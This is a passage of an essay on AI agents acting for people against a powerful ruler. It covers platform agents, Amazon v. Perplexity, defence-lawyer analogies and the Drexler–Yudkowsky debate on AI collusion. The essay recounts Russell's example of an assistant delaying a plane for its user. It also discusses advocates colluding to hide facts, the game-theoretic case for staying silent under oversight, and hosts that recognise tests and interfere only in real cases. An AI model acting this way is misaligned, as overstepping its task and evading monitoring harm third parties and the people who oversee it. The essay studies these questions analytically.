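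Such a veto also treats people less equally than it seems to, because it gives most of the power to whoever is content with things as they are. The family can use it to stop the reservoir, but the towns cannot use it to get the reservoir built. If the reservoir had been built a year earlier, the towns could veto draining it and the family could not get the land back.

People with vetoes can sell them, so a veto need not stop every project. In the example with 100 units, a single veto held jointly by the families reduces the ruler's fallback to zero and gets them 50 units. If 40 families each have a separate veto, Nash's rule extended to 41 bargainers divides the units equally, and the families get almost 98 in total. The towns would then get hardly any benefit from their own reservoir. In practice, one family that would not sell at any price could still stop the project.

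A veto held by people today can also block moral progress. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should "have a veto over the future", and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing their country in 2000. Many would have been horrified by the end of slavery, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky nonetheless considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome once and answer only yes or no.

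Arbital describes a more elaborate check. The AI would work out what everyone on Earth would want on reflection. It would then predict whether the project's contributors, on reflection, would find the result too horrible to allow. If so, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would, given the power, ignore everyone else's welfare. If the contributors would reject the new result too, the AI would shut down safely.

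The contributors would vote on the whole future at once, so they could stop a catastrophe without blocking every road and dam. But for the same reason, they would be unlikely to reject an otherwise good future over one flooded burial ground. The family could save its graves this way only if its veto covered the graves specifically.

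## Personal agents on platforms that someone else owns

Delegates inside the ruler's decision procedure would run on the ruler's computers by design. An outside advocate could end up there too, because few people own a machine that can run a highly capable AI. The family in the valley would have to wonder whether the advocate served them or the ruler, and whether the ruler would let it speak. People who send AI agents to shop for them already face small versions of both problems, and one retailer has gone to court to keep such an agent out.

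### Platform agents and agent advocates

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) classifies AI agents by who controls them. A platform is a company that connects people with what they want online, as Amazon connects shoppers with sellers. A platform agent belongs to a platform, or to a company that hopes to become one, and serves that company's interests. An agent advocate belongs to the user and acts only for them. Real agents may fall between the two.

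Kapoor and colleagues describe today's platforms as go-betweens, like matchmakers, rather than representatives of one side, like lawyers. The platforms also take a profit and decide what the two sides may do. eBay, for instance, forbids users from swapping contact details, which would let them deal with each other directly, and looks for attempts to do so. A platform that ran a user's agent would have the same motives, and the agent would know the user "like a close friend". The agent could favour sellers who pay the platform, and a user who relied on it would be less likely to notice.

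Suppose the ruler gave every household in the valley a free assistant. It might explain the reservoir clearly, fill in the compensation forms correctly and pass on every complaint, but never mention that thirty other families had refused to sign.

Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default, because platforms already have the users, the data and the money. They think agent advocates need three kinds of support.

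- **Computing power and capable models that platforms don't own.** A small company could build an advocate on a model rented from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the supplier might change its strategy. Models that anyone can download are safer, though their licences may forbid uses that cost the maker revenue. Kapoor and colleagues want democracies to fund public models, and affordable computing to run them on, because they expect that ordinary devices will be too weak for some time.
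- **Open interoperability and safety standards.** Shared protocols would let agents from different makers deal with each other. Credentials would say what an agent can do and who answers for it. Independent clearinghouses would process agents' transactions, watch for fraud and give victims some recourse.
- **Market rules.** Regulators could stop platforms from blocking agents, and could make sure that users can take their data with them when they switch to another agent.

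Companies would lose money under these conditions, so somebody has to impose them, and Kapoor and colleagues look mainly to governments. They also admit that the companies that make agent advocates will face the same temptations as platforms, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed.

### How control slips away from the user

*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) calls an AI system loyal to the extent that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose those that remain, and put the user's interests first. It discusses assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which could steer people towards particular products without telling them. An advocate for the valley would have more serious conflicts of interest, which could arise at several points.

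Developers train the model before the principal has any say. Kapoor and colleagues note that the techniques developers use to make AI behave well can also restrict what users do. A developer might reasonably train its models not to encourage people to obstruct public works. An advocate built on such a model would never suggest that the family refuse to leave, and the family might not realise anyone had removed the option.

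Whoever hosts the advocate can slow it down, switch it off or read what it knows. In a negotiation, the most sensitive thing the advocate knows is the worst offer the family would accept. If the ruler can read that, it has no reason to offer anything better.

Even an honest maker can have a financial incentive to act against the user. Aguirre and colleagues argue that conflicts are likely whenever a company's income depends on what the assistant does. A maker that earned a fee for each settlement, for example, would have an incentive to build an advocate that recommends settling. Aguirre and colleagues' remedy is to charge for the assistant itself, through a subscription or the price of a phone. A subscription removes the incentive to push settlements, but they worry that loyal assistants might then go mostly to people who can afford them. It also gives the maker a reason to keep customers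 happy, so the assistant might not tell them when their case is weak.

Kapoor and colleagues warn that a company may begin with a user-centred agent and later turn it into a platform agent. The family might choose an advocate in January for its independence, and by June an update could have made it a platform agent under the same name. By then it would know years of family history, and the family would have to start again with an agent that knew none of it if they left.

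Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough. If the law only requires companies to declare conflicts of interest, they tend to bury the declaration in their terms of use, which few people read, or to show it so often that people click it away.

### What a duty of loyalty would require

Several writers want AI agents to owe their users a fiduciary duty, as doctors and lawyers do. Aguirre and colleagues think a loyal AI could do better than a human professional because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. But its maker and its host have their own interests, so a legal duty would have to bind them too.

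Aguirre and colleagues admit that "best interest" would be hard to define in law. A person may have several interests that conflict, or one that harms somebody else. They suggest the law might treat clear disloyalty separately, such as when an assistant makes a poor choice for its user because its maker gets a kickback. A court could forbid an advocate's maker from taking money from the dam's builders even if it had not decided whether the family would be better off moving.

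The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, offers a fuller set of duties. Pattison and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that human agents owe their principals loyalty, care and obedience, and may not go beyond their assigned task. An AI agent that collected training data for its maker while running errands for its user would break that last rule. An advocate's duties of obedience and loyalty can conflict, as the roles of delegate and trustee do, so the family would still have to say which should take priority.

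An advocate can also be too loyal. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a man has promised the same evening to his wife, for their anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that true loyalty includes acting on the user's own regard for other people. In case the user has little, they suggest requiring every assistant to give others' interests some minimum weight. But if the ruler could set that minimum, it could require so much weight for the towns' water that no advocate would oppose the reservoir.

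### Amazon v. Perplexity

A loyal agent is of little use if nobody will deal with it. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent that can shop for its user. In autumn 2025 Amazon demanded that Perplexity keep the agent out of Amazon's store. According to Customer Experience Dive, Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and refusing to identify its agents. Perplexity replied that Amazon did not believe in people's "right to hire labor, to have an assistant". Amazon sued on 4 November.

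The suit relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Amazon had a helpful precedent in a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court ruled Facebook could shut out a company called Power Ventures even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company. On that view, an outside company needs the platform's permission as well as the user's.

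A district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to reach Amazon's protected systems and, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, required the company to destroy the data it had obtained that way. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later, before it took effect, and overturned it on 4 August.

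The appeals court's reasoning depended on how the agent works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The judges concluded that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person" and that the user was the one entering Amazon's computers.

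McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried that ordinary people might face criminal charges for using an agent if Amazon's reading were right. But the ruling covers only what counts as "access" under the two hacking laws, on the facts of this case.

Amazon again asked the appeals court to block Perplexity, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then went back to the lower court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges.

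### Is the user's permission enough?

The user's permission has been enough to defeat the hacking claim at this early stage, but it does not guarantee the agent access. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon may still set terms of service for its users. A shopper who sends an agent when those terms ban it may be breaking a contract. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's article whether Amazon could now pursue the shoppers instead of Perplexity.

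Amazon can also block an agent. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords. Some of these complaints are about security, but the one about personalised pages is partly commercial. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) places the dispute within a larger fight over who will control the relationship with the customer.

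Muse isn't clearly an agent advocate either, since Meta is a platform company with its own interests. A shopper who uses Muse may be dealing with two platforms, neither of which works only for the shopper.

Treating the advocate as a tool has an advantage for the resident of the valley. If the resident has a right to object, a ruler that respects this right must accept an objection that the resident signs, whoever drafted it. The disadvantage is that the advocate has no rights beyond the resident's. If residents are not allowed to see the ruler's survey, their advocates are not either, even if the advocates could make good use of it.

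### Three principles for letting agents in

A few weeks before the August ruling, Pattison and colleagues made a three-part proposal for new laws instead of more lawsuits under old ones.

Under the principle of delegation, people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, so blocking the relative also blocks the patient. One objection is that a website can forbid you to share your account with a friend. They reply that the friend would otherwise have had to pay for access, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer.

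Agents should disclose what they are and on whose authority they act. Where a person could have visited anonymously, an agent could prove that someone had authorised it without naming that person. Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, because a user whose agent is secretly slowed down will blame the agent.

Proportional restriction means that a platform may limit agents only to prevent a concrete harm. The limit must help prevent that harm, be no stricter than needed to do so, and not do more harm than good.

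Platforms refuse agents for several reasons. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question can create 20 times as much traffic as a person. Agents may also ignore the advertisements that pay for a site. And they are hard to distinguish from programs that copy websites to train AI. By one estimate, those programs produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025. Pattison and colleagues would allow limits based on real costs, and they expect identification to separate agents from the copying programs. They are less sympathetic to the objection about advertising, because the law already lets people use ad blockers.

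Platforms also argue that they own their computers and have no general duty to help rivals. Pattison and colleagues concede that US courts largely agree, and so want legislation. They note that the law has long protected some tools that come between a site and its user, such as screen readers, which read web pages aloud to blind people.

They accept that agents don't belong everywhere. In March 2026, volunteers at Wikipedia banned TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had been editing and creating articles. It was fairly well behaved, but hundreds like it could overwhelm the people who check edits. A public meeting in the valley might exclude AI speakers for a similar reason, as long as residents could still consult their advocates beforehand.

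These principles are sensible, but an independent body needs to apply them. A platform can describe almost any commercially motivated measure as necessary for security, so somebody else has to decide whether a milder one would have worked.

### When the ruler owns the computers

Amazon had to make its case to judges who could rule against it, but a ruler with final authority could write the terms of service, control access to the platform and decide complaints about both. Suppose it barred the advocates of forty families because their requests for survey data used too much computing power. Under the proportionality principle, it should first try a milder measure, such as giving all forty one shared copy of the data, but the ruler itself would decide whether that was enough.

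Transparency would also achieve less. Pattison and colleagues hope that users who learn a platform blocks their agents will switch to another, but the residents cannot switch rulers. Disclosing the ban could still help them if it persuaded people elsewhere to join their protest.

If the ruler also ran the advocates, it could weaken objections without banning anyone. Suppose an advocate needs 10,000 machine-hours to find a lower dam that spares the graves, and objections close in 30 days. With 20 machines, the advocate has 14,400 hours, which is enough. If the ruler cuts it to 10 machines, the advocate has only 7,200 hours and files its objection on time without mentioning a lower dam. To the family, it would look as if a diligent advocate had found no alternative. People in Project Deal didn't notice that they had a weaker agent, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

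Credentials would give the ruler another means of control. Kapoor and colleagues want them so that people can trust each other's agents, but whoever issues credentials can refuse them. A ruler could license only advocates that pass a safety test, and could design the test to treat advice to stay in the valley as dangerous. Several independent issuers would make this harder, if the ruler had to accept credentials from all of them.

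The family could protect its secrets by dividing the work. A small model on its own computer would hold the private facts, such as the lowest offer the family would accept, and decide what to say. It would send only narrow technical questions to the ruler's more powerful machines. To avoid revealing which dam height spares the graves, it could request the cost of twelve heights. Comet, by contrast, runs the browser on the user's computer but does much of its thinking on the company's servers. The family's arrangement would hide its intentions better, but a small model might be unable to detect wrong answers from the ruler's machines.

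A fully independent advocate needs computers that the ruler doesn't control. Even if it were much weaker than an advocate running on the ruler's computers, it could be worth having, because it could report what the stronger one had left out. Kapoor and colleagues' proposal for public computing would help only if an independent institution, rather than the ruler, owned the machines and the electricity supply and had the right to keep running.

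### How a principal could test an advocate's loyalty

The criteria that Aguirre and colleagues set out would let users or auditors inspect an assistant's goals. That is useful when a system has goals that somebody can read, but a resident would also want to see how the advocate behaves. The resident, or an organisation acting for many residents, could test this in several ways.

| Test | What it could catch | What it would miss |
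|---|---|---|
| Ask who trains, hosts and pays for the advocate | Open conflicts of interest | Secret influence, and faults nobody intended |
| Give it matched cases, half of them against the ruler | A habit of going easy on the ruler | Disloyalty saved for rare, important cases |
| Hide a known mistake in a file and see whether it speaks up | Carelessness, or a habit of silence | An advocate that reports small mistakes and hides large ones |
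| Have a second advocate review its work | Missing facts and arguments | Faults that both advocates share |
| Check that the running model is the one an auditor approved | Secret replacement | Faults the auditor missed, and limits on computing or documents |

Matched cases would give the most direct evidence of an advocate's loyalty. The tester would write pairs of disputes with the same facts, naming a private company as the opponent in one and the ruler in the other. A loyal advocate should argue equally well in both. If the advocate found the decisive argument in 60% of cases against companies but 50% of cases against the ruler, the tester would need roughly 400 cases of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An independent auditor could run that many cases, which is beyond the means of a single family.

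The test would also fail if the advocate, or the ruler hosting it, could recognise a test. A superintelligent host would know that a made-up dispute wasn't about a real valley, so it could leave the advocate alone in every invented case and interfere only in the real one.

The family could avoid this problem by giving its real case to two copies of the same advocate, one on the ruler's computers and one on an independent machine, with the same documents and amount of computing. A single difference between their answers could be chance, since AI models often answer the same question differently. If only the independent copy proposed a lower dam, and did so run after run, the family would have good reason to suspect the host. If neither copy ever proposed one, a workable lower dam might not exist, or the advocate's maker might have trained both copies not to look for one.

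## Appointed defence lawyers and the courts they depend on

An advocate that runs on the ruler's computers depends on its opponent, and many human lawyers are in a similar position. When somebody too poor to hire a lawyer faces prison in the United States, the government that prosecutes them must also pay for their defence. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how lawyers behave when they depend on the other side.

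### The lawyer as double agent

In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled that states must provide a lawyer for anyone charged with a serious crime who cannot afford one. The judges had in mind a lawyer who would fight for the client. In *The Practice of Law as Confidence Game*, the sociologist Blumberg (1967) drew on many years of practice in a big city's criminal courts to argue that defence lawyers seldom did so. More than 90% of convictions came from negotiated guilty pleas, and defence lawyers did much of the work of persuading clients to accept them.

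Blumberg's explanation is that lawyers keep returning to the same court with new clients, while each defendant only passes through. Lawyers who appear regularly need prosecutors who will bargain and judges who will do them small favours. Prosecutors and judges need guilty pleas because they have more cases than they can try. A judge might postpone a jailed client's case so that the lawyer could collect a fee before it ended, or sit through a passionate speech that the lawyer was making mainly to impress the client. After the speech, the lawyer and the prosecutor would chat like old friends. Blumberg calls such a lawyer a "double agent", but thinks nobody had to plot anything, because everyone was just keeping an overloaded court running.

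Many of these lawyers worked for paying clients, but they took the fee in advance, so a quick plea was more profitable than a long fight. Similarly, if a family in the valley paid for its own advocate, the advocate could still be captured if its maker also needed the ruler's goodwill.

Blumberg also used interviews with a random sample of 724 men who had pleaded guilty in one large court between 1962 and 1964. The men named the person who first suggested the plea and the person who influenced them most.

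| Person | First suggested a guilty plea | Had most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyer | 407 | 411 |
| Prosecutor | 67 | 116 |
| Wife | 34 | 120 |
| Fellow inmates | 119 | 14 |
| Judge | 4 | 26 |
| Others or no answer | 93 | 37 |

Almost half the men (46%) said their lawyer had raised a plea at their first meeting. After pleading guilty, 373 told a probation officer they were innocent, and only 95 clearly admitted guilt. These claims of innocence are weak evidence of wrongful convictions, because the men were awaiting sentence and many thought claiming innocence would help them.

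Blumberg claims no methodological rigour. Much of the article rests on personal observation, and the sample includes nobody who went to trial. The figures also don't show whether a lawyer was disloyal, because a good one would suggest a plea just as early if the evidence were overwhelming. Blumberg accepts that guilty defendants often benefit from the bargain, and worries more about innocent ones.

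An AI advocate has no colleagues to keep happy, and developers could start a fresh copy for every dispute, with no memory of earlier ones and no future favours to protect. But the copy would then not know, as a regular advocate would, which arguments the ruler accepts. Its maker would still want the ruler to approve its next product. If the maker trained the model to reach settlements, every copy would start with a regular advocate's habit of settling.

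### Philadelphia's one-in-five rule

*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) studies what was in effect an experiment on murder defendants in Philadelphia. From April 1993, a clerk assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a nonprofit that employs salaried public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. Because the clerk worked down a list, the two groups should have had equally difficult cases, and the defendants' ages, neighbourhoods and criminal records were similar.

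The study covers 3,157 people charged between 1994 and 2005. Many of them changed lawyers, often because of a conflict of interest or because they managed to hire somebody. By their arraignment, an early court hearing, 59.2% of the people assigned to public defenders had one, as did 15.5% of everyone else. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared people by their first assignment and scaled up the difference. Life sentences went to 26.2% of people assigned to appointed lawyers and 19.5% of those assigned to public defenders. That is a gap of 6.7 percentage points, produced by a gap of 43.7 points in who actually had a public defender, so the estimated effect of having one is

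6.7 / 43.7 ≈ 0.15

or about 15 percentage points. The estimates in the table also adjust for the remaining differences between defendants and cases.

| Outcome | Average for people assigned appointed lawyers | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | No clear difference |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower (a 19% fall) |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower (a 62% fall) |
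| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years less (a 24% fall) |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 21 points higher (a 76% rise) |

The result for life sentences is reliable. The one for murder convictions is less reliable, because without the adjustments it shrinks to 5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Public defenders' clients pleaded guilty much more often than other defendants and still did better, probably because many avoided a murder conviction by admitting a lesser charge. The defenders visited their clients repeatedly, so that a frightened young man might come to trust them enough to believe that his case was bad. Some appointed lawyers disapproved of this persuasion, and one called time with the client "highly overrated". Blumberg's count of guilty pleas is therefore weak evidence about loyalty on its own. An advocate that persuades the family to accept a lower dam may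 have served it better than one that opposes the reservoir to the end and loses.

Anderson and Heaton interviewed 20 judges and lawyers about the causes. Appointed lawyers relied on judges for their next case and for permission to hire experts, and the money came from the court's budget. Some of those interviewed said judges preferred lawyers who kept cases moving. Public defenders received a salary whatever the judges thought of them, had a fund for experts, and assigned two lawyers to every case. The study can't show which of these advantages mattered most. Anderson had spent eight years at the Defender Association, which might have influenced the interviews but could hardly have affected the clerk's list.

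Public money paid for both kinds of lawyer. An advocate funded by the ruler could perhaps stay loyal to the person it represents, as long as neither its budget nor its next case depended on how it had handled the last one.

The same design could test AI advocates on real disputes. If every fifth family that objected to a project received an independent advocate and the others received one provided by the ruler, an auditor could compare what happened to the two groups' land. The test would not need invented cases, which a superintelligent host might recognise, but the ruler could still treat the independently represented families better during the test.

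### Paying by the case

Appointed lawyers in Philadelphia had a financial reason to take murder cases to trial but none to spend time preparing them. They received $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, however long the preparation took, plus $400 for each further full day of trial.

A rule change in North Carolina gives better evidence about pay alone. In 2017 the state made six counties pay court-appointed lawyers a flat fee per case instead of an hourly rate, with fees set to keep average pay about the same. *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) compared the changes in those counties with those in counties that kept hourly pay. Under flat fees, lawyers reported 11% fewer hours per case, finished cases 25% sooner, and were 36% more likely to finish a case on the day they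 first met the client. Convictions rose by 11% and jail or prison sentences by 37%, mainly because more people pleaded guilty.

The fall in hours may partly reflect how lawyers report them, since those paid by the hour have a reason to report more, but court records show that cases did end faster. Six counties are a small sample, though Lee got similar results in tests that account for this. Lee also notes that when South Carolina switched to flat fees, reported hours fell by 48% and defendants fared no worse.

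Flat fees were associated with too many trials in Philadelphia and too many pleas in North Carolina. In both places, lawyers did more of whatever paid best for the least work. A lawyer's talent may matter less than expected. In *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon*, Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021) studied a large Texas jurisdiction where clients of court-assigned lawyers did worse than people who hired their own. Differences in the cases explained much of the gap, but much of it also arose because the same lawyers got worse results when assigned than when hired.

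An AI advocate has no financial motive of its own, but its maker pays for every hour of computing. If the maker received a flat fee for each family, it would profit most by ending the search for a lower dam early. Hourly pay would instead give the maker a reason to run up the bill, so somebody would have to check what the hours had produced.

### Safeguards and who enforces them

Confidentiality allows clients to tell their lawyers damaging facts, but it doesn't automatically extend to AI. In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Rakoff (2026) let prosecutors read 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude about his defence, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass data to the authorities. Rakoff added that the answer might have been different if the defendant's lawyers had told him to use Claude. A legislature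 could give licensed AI advocates the same protection as lawyers, but the protection also depends on having a separate judge. The prosecutors in Heppner had agreed to leave the documents unread until Rakoff ruled. A ruler that judged its own disputes would have to read a client's secrets to decide whether it was allowed to read them.

Conflict rules bar lawyers from representing clients whose interests conflict. Philadelphia's public defenders may not represent two defendants in the same case, and one defender's conflict is treated as the whole office's. If regulators treated a model's copies as one office, the same model could not act for both the valley and the towns. Separate copies can keep separate memories, so one client's secrets need not reach the other's advocate, but the copies still share a maker. Courts enforce these rules by disqualifying lawyers. That power would be dangerous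 if the ruler held it, because the ruler could disqualify the family's best advocate on the ground that another copy had once written a letter for a town.

The Philadelphia results most directly support independent funding as a safeguard. The American Bar Association's *ABA Ten Principles of a Public Defense Delivery System* (2023) recommend that a nonpartisan board without judges, prosecutors or police oversee public defenders, and that different branches of government appoint its members. Under the principles, the chief defender should lose the job only for good cause, and defenders should have at least the resources of prosecutors. Prosecutors can also call on police and crime laboratories funded from other budgets.

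Such boards can make a difference. The Sixth Amendment Center's *Calm down; the New Mexico Supreme Court did not say flat-fee contracts* describes how New Mexico's public defence commission, newly independent after years of interference by governors, voted to replace flat fees with hourly rates, though it still had to ask the legislature for the money. Under a single ruler, no separate branches would share the appointments, and the board would have no legislature to ask. Founders could give the board its own computers and savings before the ruler took power, but only the ruler's restraint or people's ability to resist would stop the ruler from taking them.

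Even now, poor defendants have little right to replace their lawyer. Lynch, in an opinion article, notes that they normally have no say in who represents them, and welcomes a pilot scheme called Client Choice that lets them pick. The hope is that lawyers will work harder if their reputation brings them clients. Changing AI advocates could be much easier than changing lawyers, but the families would need published results to choose well, and several makers to choose from that the ruler could not exclude.

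### The client sets the goal

Robert McCoy, charged with murdering three members of his estranged wife's family in Louisiana, insisted that he had been in another state. His lawyer, Larry English, thought the evidence was overwhelming and that admitting guilt was the best way to avoid a death sentence. McCoy repeatedly objected, but English told the jury that McCoy was the killer and asked for mercy. The jury returned three death verdicts.

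In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three. A lawyer manages the trial, but the client decides the aim of the defence, and may prefer a small hope of acquittal to a better chance of life in prison instead of a death sentence. McCoy did not have to show that his lawyer's decision to admit guilt had hurt his chances, because overriding his choice was itself the violation. The court distinguished an earlier case in which the client had neither approved nor opposed his lawyer's plan to admit guilt, so a client who wants this protection has to object.

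The rule fits an AI advocate well. Suppose the family insists that nobody move the dead, but the advocate decides that the graves can't be saved and offers to give them up in return for a fine new cemetery. The advocate has no right to make that offer, however shrewd it is, although it can still decide which documents to request or which argument to put first. Developers could enforce part of the rule by requiring the family's signature on any concession. It would be harder to detect an advocate that argued badly for the graves because it thought they couldn't be saved.

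Enforcement would be difficult under a superintelligent ruler. The trial judge had allowed McCoy's lawyer, English, to admit McCoy's guilt, and Louisiana's highest court had approved. McCoy won because the US Supreme Court could overrule both. If the ruler accepted a concession that the family had never made, the family could appeal only to the ruler.

### What lawyers have that advocates would lack

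The comparison with defence lawyers is too favourable to the ruler in two ways. Courts are bound by law, however imperfectly they follow it, so a lawyer who finds missing evidence can use it. Plea bargaining also works partly because courts are bound by law. A prosecutor offers a lesser charge because a trial takes time and the prosecution might lose. A ruler that isn't short of time and can't lose has little reason to offer the family anything.

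Lawyers are also roughly as able as the judges and prosecutors they face, and often have the same training. Philadelphia's public defenders did better largely through preparation. Nobody knows how much preparation would achieve against an opponent that had already analysed every document better than the advocate could. It would probably help most where the client was the only source of information. The defenders' long visits helped clients talk about childhood neglect and abuse, and this evidence could persuade a jury to spare their lives. Similar visits to the valley might reveal a grave that no survey records.

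## Whether advocates and ruler would collude

The defence lawyers Blumberg described served the courts at their clients' expense without anybody plotting. AI advocates might do the same, or they might conspire with one another or with the ruler. If the ruler hides the fact that there are graves below the waterline, and a hundred families each have an advocate studying the plan, the ruler can keep the secret only if all hundred advocates stay silent.

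How likely the advocates are to collude with the ruler depends on who is right in an old disagreement between Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised coherent extrapolated volition. Drexler thinks designers can arrange very capable AI systems so that they won't cooperate against people. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable systems to cooperate with each other and leave people out.

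### Drexler's conditions

The engineer's argument, in Drexler (2019), *Reframing Superintelligence*, disputes the common belief that several superintelligent systems would inevitably act as one and so be no safer than a single system. Drexler imagines some systems proposing answers to questions and others looking for faults in those answers, and assumes that any of them might try to deceive. Whether they could deceive together depends on their circumstances. The last column of the table shows how these circumstances apply to the valley.

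| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Advocates in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Many, if each family has its own |
| A plot that works even if some refuse to join | A plot that fails if anyone refuses | One map of the graves exposes the lie |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Depends on who builds them |
| Free communication | A few limited channels | They talk to each other and to the ruler |
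| Repeated dealings in plain view | One-off decisions that others can't easily observe | Negotiations last many rounds |
| Common knowledge of all this | Ignorance of it | Everyone knows who represents whom |

Drexler points out that most of the middle column is good engineering even when collusion isn't a concern. Different systems propose better answers than copies of one system do, critics catch mistakes, and a model that starts each problem from scratch gives more consistent results.

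The valley's advocates do well on numbers and on the power of a single defector, but badly on the last three rows. The forty families gain when their advocates exchange maps, but the same contact allows an advocate to receive a proposal to keep quiet. The families could use some AI systems to bargain for them and others to examine the ruler's survey. Each examiner would do this only once, with no contact with the bargainers and no future dealings with the ruler.

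Superintelligent systems might be able to collude without sending messages, because each could infer that others like it exist and would arrive at the same plan. Drexler replies that each would also infer that there are systems unlike itself whose job is to expose it, and so would see that collusion was risky. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for an entirely selfish superintelligence. Copies of one model are a harder case, and Drexler would often count their testimony as coming from a single source. But auditors could restart a stored copy many times from the same point and vary the questions, which would make some lies hard to keep up.

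Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. Showing that collusion is inevitable would take an argument that covers every arrangement, and in 2022 Drexler said that nobody had made one. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether the idea deserves research, but a family relying on a particular arrangement needs a stricter standard because it has to know that this arrangement will work.

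### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Drexler in 2022. Suppose twenty systems, all much cleverer than people, would all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. Yudkowsky thinks it arrogant to expect that people could arrange for them to betray each other anyway. Each system could work out how the others reason and cooperate with those likely enough to cooperate in return. People could not take part, because they can't predict the systems well enough to offer cooperation on the same terms.

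The systems don't need to share a goal. Suppose two of them each want control of the valley, which is worth 1 to whichever gets it and 0 to the other, and that people will switch both off if either reports the other. Being switched off is worth 0. If they keep quiet and later toss a coin for the valley, each can expect

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

so both prefer silence. The incentive disappears only if their goals are exact opposites. If losing the valley to the other is worth −1, silence is worth

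½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0

which is no better than being switched off. Yudkowsky endorsed reasoning of this kind and doubted that anyone could build systems with precisely opposed goals using present methods. AI debate gives its two sides opposite scores, but a system trained on a score may come to want something else.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post comparing Yudkowsky's view with a more optimistic one, uses cats to illustrate the problem. Cats get humans to feed them, pet them and often pay for their medical care. But humans also cooperate with each other to have cats spayed, and cats have no say in that decision. The resident's advocate might likewise serve the resident well every day while settling the valley's future with the ruler, without the resident having a say.

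A ruler can bribe an advocate into silence only with something the advocate wants. If the advocate wants only what the family wants, the ruler has nothing to offer except keeping the graves dry. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires advocates that already have some aim of their own, and he expects present training methods to produce such aims. One of his critics argued that partly loyal systems might find each other and form a coalition that favoured people, because they would share a concern for people. Even then, people might benefit from the coalition without having much say in what it did.

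Yudkowsky accepts that people could probably keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but doubts that weak systems could achieve enough before stronger ones arrived. He also thinks it is dangerous to build AIs that watch each other for lies, because the work teaches them to reason about minds and deception. The families can hardly avoid this danger, since an advocate that could not reason about deception would be little use against a ruler that deceives.

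Experiments could test part of the disagreement. Researchers could reward a group of AI systems for jointly hiding a fact, change Drexler's conditions one at a time, and repeat the test with stronger models. The results would support Yudkowsky's view if stronger models colluded with fewer messages and less in common, and Drexler's if differences between the systems kept breaking up collusion as the models improved. Good behaviour by today's models would be weak evidence about a superintelligence, which could collude in ways they can't or recognise that it was being tested.

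### A hundred advocates or two and a half

Advocates can all stay silent without colluding if they all miss the same thing. Suppose each of the hundred has a 5% chance of exposing the ruler's lie. If their chances are independent, the probability that none of them does so is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. If they are copies that act alike, either all of them notice the lie or none does, so the probability of silence is 95%. The other 99 advocates add nothing.

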